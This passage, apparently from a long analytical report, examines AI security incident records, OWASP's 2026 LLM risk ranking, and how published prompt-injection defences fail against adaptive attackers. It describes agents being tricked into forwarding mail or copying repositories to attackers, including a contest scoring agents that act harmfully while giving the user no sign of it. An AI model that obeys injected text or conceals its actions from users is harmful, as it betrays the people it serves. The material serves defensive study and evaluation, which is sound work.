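| Meta's internal agent | The agent exposed data after a failure of permissions or configuration | No attacker | No |
| Vertex AI, Google's AI cloud platform | An agent with too many default permissions could reach other cloud resources | Researchers | No |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | A source code leak, and a malware campaign that used it as a lure | Attackers | No |
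| Mercor, an AI data supplier | A breach linked to compromised versions of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to models | Attackers | No |
| Flowise, a tool for building LLM applications | A flaw let outsiders run their own code | Attackers | Yes |
| Grafana, a monitoring product | Indirect prompt injection could get data out through an AI feature | No attack on a customer reported | No |

A researcher who searched only for CVE numbers would miss seven of the eight. Most of these gaps are expected, because a CVE number identifies a flaw in a product and isn't needed to describe a deleted inbox or a breach in which the AI belonged to the attackers. SC Media reports that OWASP itself attributes many of the risks to misconfiguration, excessive permissions and poor design rather than traditional software bugs. The lack of a CVE number for Grafana is less expected, because the weakness was in a named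 product.

The list also shows how people retelling a demonstration can describe it as an attack. SC Media says that researchers uncovered the Vertex AI weakness, but Claw Times says that the platform "was exploited". Claw Times also says that OWASP files the Mexican breach partly under excessive agency, which is an odd fit because that entry is about developers who give their own systems too much power. Anyone counting cases of excessive agency from the roundup would include the breach.

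OWASP describes the second-quarter edition as "six selected cases" and says it includes both incidents and technical disclosures. The third-quarter edition gives CVE numbers "where available", which suggests that some cases again lack one. Because OWASP picks the cases, neither the one-in-eight figure nor a tally across all three editions can be used to estimate how often AI attacks get a CVE number. OWASP says the first edition is not meant to be exhaustive.

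The editions are also awkward to combine. The first runs to 11 April and the second begins on 1 April, so a case from early April could appear in both. The first uses the 2025 codes for LLM risks and the third uses the 2026 codes, so LLM06 means a different risk in each.

### What incident responders see

Incident-response firms work inside the victim's systems, so they can see evidence that journalists never see. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Outsiders can't inspect most of that evidence, and the cases come from organisations that noticed a problem and could pay for help.

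*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises Google and Mandiant's September 2026 report on AI risk, which combines several kinds of evidence, including real cases. In March, Mandiant responded to supply chain compromises linked to a group called TeamPCP, which stole AI service credentials and proprietary AI data. The group's techniques included prompt injection against coding assistants and against security scanners built on language models.

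Other findings come from threat intelligence. In February, VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, found add-ons for OpenClaw that posed as ordinary automation packages but contained backdoors and password-stealing software. This shows that somebody tried to infect people, but not how many users installed the add-ons.

Mandiant bases its statement that prompt injection "remains a primary attack vector" on its own authorised tests. In one, testers persuaded a company's internal assistant, which managed code repositories, that it was taking part in an approved security exercise. The assistant then copied sensitive repositories to a GitHub account the testers controlled. The company allowed connections to GitHub, so the network rules didn't stop the transfer. The test is good evidence that this company's permissions were too broad, but it doesn't show whether thieves are doing the same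 elsewhere.

In the March edition, *AI risk and resilience* (2026), Mandiant says that companies' most pressing challenges are rarely novel "AI-specific" attacks such as model theft. The distinction matters because a reader who saw only the firm's test results could come away with a different impression.

### The case for separate AI security reporting

Bieringer and colleagues think neither harm reporting nor vulnerability reporting can be extended to cover attacks on AI, and call the attempt "doomed to fail".

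Harm reports leave out information about the attacker. The OECD's common framework, which draft standards are building on, has 29 fields for details such as who suffered harm and how, but none covers the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness. The OECD article explains why security teams need that information. For example, people might alter their appearance so that a home security camera fails to recognise them as human. Before publicising the trick, the maker would want to know how easy it is, how many people already know it and whether other cameras share the vulnerable component. There is a case for keeping a weakness quiet until the maker has a fix if few attackers know of it, but doing so only hurts defenders if attackers all know.

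CVE has the opposite problem, because it was built around flaws in particular pieces of software. Bieringer and colleagues argue that many weaknesses in AI affect nearly every model, so recording that one more model has them adds little. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software gives the maker time to prepare a fix before publishing, but a flaw in AI may have no fix. Outsiders also can't easily confirm a report when the company keeps its model and data secret, and the cause may lie in training data or in a component from another firm. Flaws in agents are even harder to report, since a useful report would have to describe the models, the tools and the agent's setting.

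Bieringer and colleagues propose recording which weaknesses attackers exploit, along with the model version, its intended use and the defences in place. If a company can't share its model, it could reproduce the underlying problem on a public one. Companies could also release harmful inputs in batches, which would give providers time to adapt. An independent body would receive reports in confidence, verify them and publish sensitive details only in aggregate. They are wary of giving this job to a national government, and point to the warning in April 2025 that US funding for the CVE database was running out.

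"Doomed to fail" is too strong for LLM applications as a whole. Flowise's flaw was easy to record in CVE, and vendors can often close a route by which data escapes even when the model can still be manipulated. The argument is much stronger for Mara's case, where the assistant did what its permissions allowed and there may be no defect to register.

Bieringer and colleagues want reports to be quick and easy because incidents could be very frequent, but they also say that only large amounts of detail will show whether an attack would work elsewhere. They hope to achieve both by reusing documents that companies already write about their models and by making reports machine-readable. That should supply the version number, but somebody still has to reconstruct what the attacker did. A confidential channel would make reporting less risky for a company, but it wouldn't give the company much reason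 to do that work.

The OECD article is more conciliatory and suggests either explicitly excluding security incidents from the common framework or adding fields that apply only to them. It also warns against requiring attack documentation for a robot injury or a human rights complaint. Because people often can't tell at first whether an attacker was involved, it recommends a clear way to move a case from safety to security. Mara's employer would need this if it first took the forwarded emails for a malfunction. The article and the position paper share authors, so their agreement is not independent support, and the article states that its views are not necessarily the OECD's.

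### Why counts mislead in both directions

Most public lists exist to warn defenders, who have to fix a serious weakness whether or not anyone has exploited it, so it makes sense for the lists to include both demonstrations and thefts. PointGuard AI's tracker scores the ChatGPT test on the same severity scale as the theft of AI access keys from users of a coding service called OpenCode, some of whom found overnight charges of more than $1,000. But the total number of entries is not a count of attacks, because some entries are only demonstrations.

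Public records also differ in what they count as an incident. Bieringer and colleagues use a standard definition under which an incident "actually or potentially" endangers a system, and their paper also covers weaknesses found in authorised tests. Under this definition, a successful demonstration can count as an incident even if there was no victim. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index, has more than 7,000 entries, while OWASP's first two roundups of 2026 have eight and six. The difference reflects what the editors choose to include more than how often attackers succeed.

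The number of disclosed vulnerabilities may rise only because more people are looking for them. Carrier Management (2026), citing research by Beazley Security, reports that newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 36% in the second quarter of 2026 compared with the previous quarter. Beazley Security attributes the increase to researchers using AI agents. Over the same period, additions to the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation rose by only 10%. These figures cover software in general, and some exploitation goes unconfirmed, but they show that disclosures can rise much faster than known attacks.

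Low incident counts are harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection remains the biggest LLM risk on OWASP's list despite limited incidents. Strong defences could help explain the low number, but they probably don't fully explain it, because Mandiant's testers keep succeeding with prompt injection on real corporate systems. However, the testers are skilled and persistent, and clients presumably fix the weaknesses they find.

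Prompt injection may instead be rare because criminals have easier options. Google Cloud says the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures. If that is the reason, the count could rise quickly once the easier methods stop working or agents gain access to more valuable things.

Some prompt injection cases are certainly recorded under other categories. TeamPCP used prompt injection, but a database with one category per case would probably list its attacks as supply chain compromises. Researchers could find such cases by rereading existing records for the path each attacker took, which is slow but needs no new evidence.

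Finding attacks that nobody noticed at the time depends on what the victims stored. CoSAI advises preserving prompts and responses after an incident, but a company can do this only if it was already storing them.

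## OWASP's test of its own ranking against 6,639 incidents

Public records miss many attacks, but they allow a rough check on whether a checklist ranks risks sensibly. OWASP tried this for the 2026 edition of its LLM list, after basing earlier rankings only on practitioners' judgment. Steve Wilson told the software security company ReversingLabs, in an interview for its blog, that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

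Lambros and Wilson describe the check in a study they call exploratory and separate from the official list. They lead the list project, and Wilson is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*. Their main result is unfavorable to the list, because the ranking by vote and the ranking by incidents agree only weakly. Their claim that the practitioners' ranking is "robust" is much harder to accept, because the tests they cite for it measure something else.

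### How the records got their labels

Lambros and Wilson began with a snapshot of 7,714 records from CVE, GitHub's advisory database, OSV (a database of flaws in open-source software) and the AIAAIC register of AI harms. They searched the three vulnerability databases for AI-related keywords, which also returned flaws in machine-learning software unrelated to language models. Of the 7,714 records, 6,639 received a usable label.

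The labelling scheme had 20 categories: the ten entries of the 2025 list, six new candidates, such as attacks through MCP, and four narrower risks that OWASP planned to merge into existing entries. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read each record separately and chose one category, or "out of scope" if none fitted. A biased hiring tool, for example, would be out of scope because it is an AI harm but not a weakness in a language model. The models' consensus put 2,394 records out of scope, leaving 4,245 that concern risks in the scheme.

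Lambros and Wilson then checked how often the labels were right. One reviewer read 1,200 records and chose a category for each from the text alone. The reviewer then looked at the three models' votes and made a final decision, which became the answer key for that record. The study also uses 323 hand checks of individual labels, all on records from the vulnerability databases.

### Correcting the counts for labelling errors

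A labelling system can go wrong in two ways. It can put records in a category where they don't belong, and it can miss records that do belong there. Precision is the share of the records in a category that truly belong to it. Recall is the share of the true cases that the system found. Together they give a simple correction:

true count ≈ labelled count × precision ÷ recall

Suppose the system labels 80 records as vector and embedding weaknesses, the entry about flaws in similarity search. Lambros and Wilson measured the system's precision on this entry at 13%, so about 10.4 of the 80 labels would be correct. If recall were 50% (an invented figure), the system would have found half of the true cases, and the corrected count would be about 21.

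Precision was 93% for prompt injection and supply chain but 31% for hidden context exposure, because many attackers extract the hidden text to write a better injection and the labels don't clearly separate the two. A raw count would therefore exaggerate some risks far more than others.

In one passage, Lambros and Wilson write that low-precision entries get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. But wrongly included records inflate a count, so in the formula low precision lowers the corrected figure, and only low recall raises it. The corrected figure exceeds the labelled one only if recall is lower than precision. For that to happen with vector and embedding weaknesses, the system would have to miss more than 87% of the true cases. Elsewhere, Lambros and Wilson correctly say that better-measured entries are corrected slightly downward, so the mistake may be in the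 wording and not in the calculation, which readers could check in the public code.

Unlike the formula, the full calculation treats precision and recall as uncertain. It draws 16,000 plausible sets of true rates and ranks the risk categories in each set, which gives each category a range of ranks instead of a single rank.

The ranges are widest where Lambros and Wilson had to assume the error rates. Nobody checked precision on the harm register, so they assumed a value that averages 50%. They also had no direct measure of the register's recall for 16 of the 20 categories, and assumed about 1%. In the simple formula, those two assumptions would turn one record into about 50, so a handful of news stories could move a category far up the ranking.

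### Combining the vote with the incidents

The vote came from a survey in which about 29 practitioners scored the importance of each candidate risk. Accounts of the list tend to suggest that more people voted. OWASP says that hundreds of experts developed the new edition, and Invicti defends the small weight on incident data by citing the judgment of "hundreds of practitioners". Hundreds of people may well have contributed to the document without taking part in the survey.

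To combine the two rankings, Lambros and Wilson convert each risk's result in the survey and in the incident data to a common scale that shows how far it lies above or below average. The vote then gets 75% of the weight and the incident data 25%. With invented numbers, a risk that scores 1.6 in the vote and −0.8 in the incident data ends up with:

0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × (−0.8) = 1.0

A risk that scores 0.8 on both measures gets a final score of 0.8 and ranks lower. A risk that voters favour can therefore outrank one that scores well on both, even when the favoured risk has a below-average incident rate.

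Three entries are ranked by the vote alone, without the 25%: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption. Nearly all the records for these entries come from one kind of source, and Lambros and Wilson couldn't estimate how many cases were missing.

Lambros and Wilson give two reasons for the lopsided weights. The list is meant to express a consensus of practitioners, and the incident data are too patchy to override it. Both are reasonable, but they support giving the data a low weight without showing why it should be 25%.

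### Where the two rankings disagree

The study measures agreement with weighted kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The result is 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes 0, so chance could explain all of the agreement, but it also includes values that would mean fairly good agreement. It is this wide partly because only 17 of the 20 categories could be included.

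Five risks account for the largest gaps. The brackets give the 90% range for each rank.

| Risk | Rank by vote | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Ranking by incidents gives ranges so wide that the single figures are misleading. OWASP says prompt injection would miss the top ten on incidents alone. That fits the middle estimate of twelfth place, but the same data are compatible with fourth.

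Persistent memory poisoning means planting false or hostile text in what an agent remembers between sessions. Lambros and Wilson say that this and the MCP risk have few incidents because they are new. They argue that a list meant to warn people should let expert judgment lead on new threats. That is a good argument, since a checklist that waits for many incidents is of little use as a warning. But OWASP gave neither risk its own entry in the top ten, even though the voters ranked them fourth and seventh. According to Invicti, the prompt injection entry now covers injections that persist in memory, and OWASP's list for agents has its own entry on memory poisoning. The argument also doesn't justify ranking prompt injection first, because prompt injection is among the oldest known attacks on language models.

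### The "defence effect" and a rival explanation

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to strong defences, which it says keep cases out of public databases. It calls this a "defense effect". Invicti goes further and describes the low count as a measure of defensive spending.

Lambros and Wilson offer the same explanation, but they have no data on how many injections attackers attempted, how many failed or how much companies spent on stopping them. A test of the explanation might compare logs from well-defended and poorly defended companies that run the same product.

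The explanation also fits these records badly. Most come from vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not anybody has exploited them. If Mara's employer blocks the stranger's email, a researcher can still report the weakness in the assistant. Heavy interest in prompt injection might raise the count, because more people would be looking for it.

The count of flaws could be low because product makers have built more resistant products. But Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which makes that explanation harder to accept. Both could be true if the controls around the model are stopping attacks that the model itself increasingly misses, but that would need separate evidence.

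Another problem is that no count could move prompt injection down the list if OWASP takes a high count as a sign that a risk is serious and a low count as a sign that teams are working hard against a serious risk.

The labels may explain much of the gap, because each record gets one category but a single attack can fit several. The theft from Mara began with prompt injection, succeeded because of excessive agency and ended in the disclosure of sensitive information, so a labeller could defend any of the three categories. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, reproduces a similar case from OWASP's own prompt injection entry. An attacker plants text in an issue tracker or support ticket, and a user's model then copies out repositories or databases using that user's access.

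A diagram in the 2026 document shows how the entries overlap. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a close reading published on a Taiwanese technology site, describes the diagram as a set of rings, with routes of entry on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre. Excessive agency is an amplifier because it can turn an injection that would only have produced a wrong answer into one that sends data out. OWASP's diagram therefore presents the entries as stages of an attack, whereas counting incidents requires choosing between them.

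A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 attacks all begin with prompt injection. Sixty leak data, 25 cause damage through a tool and 15 only produce a strange answer. A labeller who classifies attacks by their result would file 60 under disclosure, 25 under excessive agency and only 15 under prompt injection, even though prompt injection started all 100 and defences had not improved.

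Some of the study's findings fit this account. The classifier behind the incident counts puts too many records under sensitive information disclosure, where injections that leak data would end up. The high precision for prompt injection also fits, because a classifier that uses the category only for the clearest cases will nearly always be right but can still miss many others. The correction for recall would recover the missed cases only if the human reviewer labelled incidents by cause, because labelling them by result would introduce the same bias into the labels used to check the classifier.

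None of this proves that labelling is the main reason. Vendors also decline to register some injection flaws, as OpenAI did with the ChatGPT test, and defence may be part of the reason too. Labelling is the easiest of the three explanations to check, because Lambros and Wilson have published the text of 6,142 records. A researcher could reread those filed under disclosure and count how many began with an injection. Giving each record several labels, as a study of software advisories has done, would remove the need to choose between injection and disclosure.

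### What the misinformation records contain

Misinformation has the widest gap in the opposite direction, which OWASP interprets as a warning about agents. When a model's output triggers a tool, a wrong answer leads to a wrong action, and OWASP says this happens more often in the incidents than voters assume. Invicti calls the entry's rise from ninth to seventh "probably still conservative".

The records give that reading little support. Lambros and Wilson attribute the high rank to deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in the harm register. Those are mostly cases of people using AI to deceive other people, which is a different problem from an agent acting on its own mistake. The register also supplied only about 5% of the records, and its labels, unlike the others, were not checked for precision. Lambros and Wilson also warn that the gap does not measure how underrated misinformation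 is.

A deepfake of a politician could fit equally well under weaponised LLM abuse, which covers people using AI to attack others, or under a category for attacks that work through images, video and sound. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that even human reviewers found these categories hard to separate.

OWASP attributes the 863 incidents of weaponised abuse to a definition broad enough to include disinformation and deepfakes. But if that figure counts labelled records, at least 521 of them must come from the vulnerability databases, since the harm register has only 342 records in total. Databases of software flaws would not normally include deepfakes, so many of these records may be ordinary flaws under the wrong label.

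### One reviewer and an old set of models

The answer key matters because Lambros and Wilson use it to correct the counts and to judge the classifiers. The reviewer's first choice, made without seeing the models' votes, differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time. The reviewer's final decisions overrode the consensus on 553 of the 1,200 records, or 46%.

If the 75% covers the whole key, the difference between the two figures means the reviewer must have switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases after seeing it. The reviewer may have noticed something they had missed, or may have deferred to three votes in a doubtful case. With only one reviewer, there is no way to tell how often each happened.

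Lambros and Wilson attribute the high rates to ambiguous categories and call the single reviewer the study's central limitation. A second reviewer could test whether the categories are ambiguous, as a second coder did for Barrera and colleagues' categories of security advice. The published key includes both the first and final choices, so this work could begin immediately.

The claim that the ranking is robust comes from a comparison of classifiers. Before running it, Lambros and Wilson defined what would count as outperforming the classifier that had produced the original incident ranking. Four other models then relabelled the test records, and none outperformed it. The original classifier scored 0.863 on balanced accuracy, and the best of the four, Llama 405B, scored 0.744. The original classifier's order of risks also closely matched the order from the answer key, with a rank correlation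 of 0.918, where 1 means identical.

This is decent evidence that swapping one of these classifiers for another would not reorder the incident ranking. But the original classifier has a serious defect. It never labels a record "out of scope", so it wrongly assigns a category to the roughly 38% of the answer key that belongs in none. Balanced accuracy gives a small category as much weight as a large one, so a classifier can fail on more than a third of the records and still score well. One of the challengers correctly labelled about half of the out-of-scope records. Lambros and Wilson accept that the challengers are better at this, but report that their reweighted tests still found no reliable improvement in the order of risks.

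The study doesn't name the original classifier. In some passages, "our classifier" means the three models voting together, but those models could answer "out of scope" and did so 2,394 times. Readers have to work out from context which system produced each figure.

The choice of challengers was also narrow. Three of the four are models that originally sorted the records, and the fourth is Mistral Large from November 2024. Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 also date from 2024. Lambros and Wilson call all four "frontier" models, but none was close to the frontier by August 2026, so the test doesn't show whether a current model would label the records differently.

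The contest tests how stable the incident ranking is. Even a perfect result would not show that the practitioners ranked the risks correctly, because their votes don't depend on the labels a classifier assigns. The incident ranking barely agrees with those votes.

Lambros and Wilson also tried the scheme on 46 incidents involving agents, which a separate OWASP group had collected. Their labels matched 26% of the ones already assigned. If each incident had one label, that is about 12 matches, which is better than the two or so expected from random guessing among 20 categories. Lambros and Wilson present the result only as modest corroboration. The support is weak, especially since the 2026 list changed most in its treatment of agents.

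### Counting without severity

Every record counts once, however much harm it involved, so a flaw in a package that few people use affects the ranking as much as the breach of Mexican government agencies would.

The practitioners, by contrast, scored importance, which most people would judge partly by how bad the damage could be. Suppose one risk produces 200 flaws that each crash a service for a few minutes, and another produces five thefts of customer records. The first ranks far higher by count, but a voter might reasonably rank the second higher. The two rankings could therefore disagree even if the survey and the labels were both perfect. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflect what has gone wrong.

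Many entries in vulnerability databases already have a severity score, which could at least separate minor flaws from critical ones. Outsiders would struggle to add these scores to the published labels, because the labels use internal record numbers that don't link back to CVE or the other sources. They would have to match the records by their text.

### Which of the 2026 changes the data support

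OWASP kept all ten subjects from 2025 but changed the rank of eight. It also widened several entries. The data and model poisoning entry now includes attacks that use fine-tuning (further training) to undo a model's safety behaviour. The unbounded consumption entry now focuses on the gap between what an attack costs the attacker and what it costs the victim.

The blended analysis supports only a coarse ranking of the ten entries. Lambros and Wilson sort them into a leading pair, a middle group and a tail, and decline to rank the last four.

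| Entry | 2025 → 2026 | What the blended analysis supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 → 1 | A place in the leading pair |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 → 2 | A place in the leading pair |
| Excessive agency | 6 → 3 | A clear rise into the middle group |
| Supply chain | 3 → 4 | A place in the middle group, in no firm order |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 → 5 | A place in the middle group, by vote alone |
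| Unbounded consumption | 10 → 6 | The top of the tail, by vote alone |
| Misinformation | 9 → 7 | A place in the tail, in no firm order |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 → 8 | A place in the tail, in no firm order |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 → 9 | A place in the tail, by vote alone |
| Improper output handling | 5 → 10 | A fall out of the top five, but not last place |

Even first place depends on the method. The main blend ranks prompt injection above disclosure, but a simpler version that uses only the order of the risks, not the gaps between them, reverses the two. Lambros and Wilson therefore report no clear winner.

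Excessive agency has the best-supported move in the ranking, but the evidence is weaker than Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity suggests in OWASP's announcement. He says experts and the record agree most clearly on this risk, whereas Lambros and Wilson name sensitive information disclosure as the high-ranking risk on which they agree. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that excessive agency clearly belongs in the middle group once the vote has three-quarters of the weight. Its exact position in that group is uncertain because its range overlaps with those of supply chain and poisoning.

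Incident counts did not contribute to the rise of unbounded consumption in the ranking. Practitioners have a plausible argument for the higher rank. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of paid operations. But the entry reached the top five in only about a third of the 16,000 draws.

Merging narrow risks into broader entries also affects the order. The broader entry adds the narrow one's incidents to its own and keeps the better of their two ranks in the vote, so a merger can only help it. Prompt injection probably gained from absorbing attacks through images and sound, which its 2026 text now covers. The original classifier assigns too many incidents to the category for those attacks.

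The changes in rank can't show whether a risk has grown or shrunk since 2025. The earlier list used no incident data, so a risk may have moved because of the new method, a different group of voters or a wider definition. The study uses a single snapshot of records, so it can't confirm Invicti and Patel's explanation that improper output handling fell because everything above it became more urgent.

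The evidence is good enough for Mara's employer to deal with the assistant's excess permissions early, but not to leave output handling until last. The 2026 entry on output handling now covers programs that automatically load outside images or links in a model's answer. An attacker could use such a link to send payment details out of a mailbox that the assistant can only read.

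## Advice against prompt injection and how it holds up under attack

Taking away the assistant's send function would protect Mara's invoices, but a stranger's text could still mislead the model. Much of the published advice tries to prevent that by telling developers to write firmer instructions, mark untrusted text, put filters around the model or use a model trained to resist attacks. These measures usually score well against attacks written before the defence existed, but far worse when the attacker can watch an attempt fail and write a better one.

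### What each measure does

The easiest measure to adopt is a firmer system prompt that, for example, tells the assistant never to act on requests inside an email. A variant, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model reads the request last.

Developers can also mark which parts of the input are data, and the best-known version of this is Microsoft's "spotlighting". David C cites Microsoft's finding that such marks make injection harder, and says that even putting outside content in XML tags can help. But marks and firmer prompts only add text to the input that already contains the attack, so they can't force the model to follow them.

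A guardrail is a separate filter, usually a smaller model, that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything suspicious. Its developers typically train it on harmless prompts and known attacks. Companies like guardrails because they can add one without changing the main model.

Developers can train the main model itself to resist injections by showing it many of them and rewarding it for sticking to the user's task. Meta's researchers helped to train one such model, MetaSecAlign, which followed the attacker in 2% of cases on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks with ready-made attacks.

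Some researchers have also tried hidden checks. A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task the second time. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material the agent read, not from the user.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences of these kinds. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the tests concerned prompt injection, and the other two concerned jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's limits. For most of the 12, the developers had reported that attacks almost never worked.

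In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes a text, runs it against the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to write the next text. The team ran this loop with three kinds of program and also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

| Measure | Defence | Success rate of the team's automated attacks |
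|---|---|---|
| Firmer prompts | Prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Marking text | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

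Spotlighting and sandwiching kept the success rate of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks as low as 1%, but contest participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Much the same types of attack worked with these prompting defences as without them.

PIGuard held up best of the filters, though it still failed more than half the time. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful injections looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail. The filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

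The percentages can't be used to rank the measures, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in its original set-up, and these set-ups differed. The attackers also had advantages that a stranger writing to Mara would lack. The program that attacked the filters could see the filter's confidence score on each attempt, and the team set no tight limit on computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. On a subset of scenarios, the contestants together succeeded every time and the search program 69% of the time, but the contestants were credited with breaking a scenario if any one of hundreds of people got through. The study is strong evidence that a skilled and patient attacker can defeat these defences, but it doesn't measure how many thieves are that skilled or patient.

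### Why fixed tests overstate protection

A fixed test uses the same attacks on every defence, and those attacks are usually public. Developers can train on them or on similar ones, so a good score may mean only that the defence works against familiar attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

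Tests that use fixed attacks also become outdated. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) say in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that such attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. If a vendor adds a filter to a current model and reports a 1% attack success rate on such a test, the model may have done as well without the filter.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each defence, using two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, so the result depends heavily on the attacker and their budget.

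Fixed collections can also mislead the people who train models. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Sweden. They ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods not used in training either one.

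The copy trained on more attacks did worse. In the worst case, attackers hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The test is small, and the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, but the copy trained on more attacks did worse in three of the four set-ups they tried. The researchers think many of the extra attacks were rewordings of the same trick. A vendor's claim to have tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks is therefore little evidence that the agent is secure unless the vendor also says how much the attacks differ.

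The paper's own training method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept revising for about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The agent also finished slightly more ordinary tasks than before, whereas some hardened agents learn to give up whenever the material they read looks suspicious.

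A test that allows only one attempt can also mislead. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulates an agent that attackers fool 62.8% of the time when it has no defence. Marking and a filter together cut the success rate to 6.6% for a single attempt. Attackers with up to 25 attempts succeeded every time, but the simulation assumes that the guardrails weaken with repeated attempts.

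The figure would be high even without that assumption. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 6.6% and 25 attempts, the formula gives about an 82% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one message will block an identical copy, but they come closer to independent when the attacker rewrites the message each time.

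### What a large contest and the newest models show

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public contest on indirect injection. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with government AI institutes and several of the companies whose models were tested. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios involving ordinary tools, coding or operating a computer screen.

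In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Mara's assistant failed the same way when it forwarded her mail and then wrote a normal summary. Participants succeeded against every model, 8,648 times in total, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, so the participants had not run out of ideas when the contest ended.

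Dziemian and colleagues warn that these rates don't measure how often attacks happen in the world. Participants saw the conversation before writing their attacks and knew which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would have to find out or guess these things. The researchers call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, but the bound applies only to attackers about as skilled as the participants.

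Gray Swan has repeated the contest through 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. A three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents is also under way, with Reflection among its sponsors.

Newer models do much better on the contest's attacks. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, in which recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude score below 1%. But that figure comes from replaying attacks already collected in the contest, which makes those attacks another fixed test for a new model.

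The DeepMind team therefore built a stronger attacker from sixteen AI agents, which work in eight pairs and share their notes and best results. Together they get up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every try.

| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
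|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon seemed to resist every attack until it faced an attacker as capable as itself. Attackers also improved when they could learn from earlier successes. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash starting with an empty collection of strategies, Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios. When Argon could add each working strategy to the collection and reuse it, that fell to 5%.

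The score below 1% on the contest's attacks and the failure in 34% of scenarios here do not necessarily conflict, because the first is a share of attacks and the second is a share of scenarios after hundreds of tries. By the formula above, a chance of about 0.13% per try would break 34% of scenarios in 320 tries. A buyer who reads "under 1%" in a safety report needs to know how many tries the attacker had.

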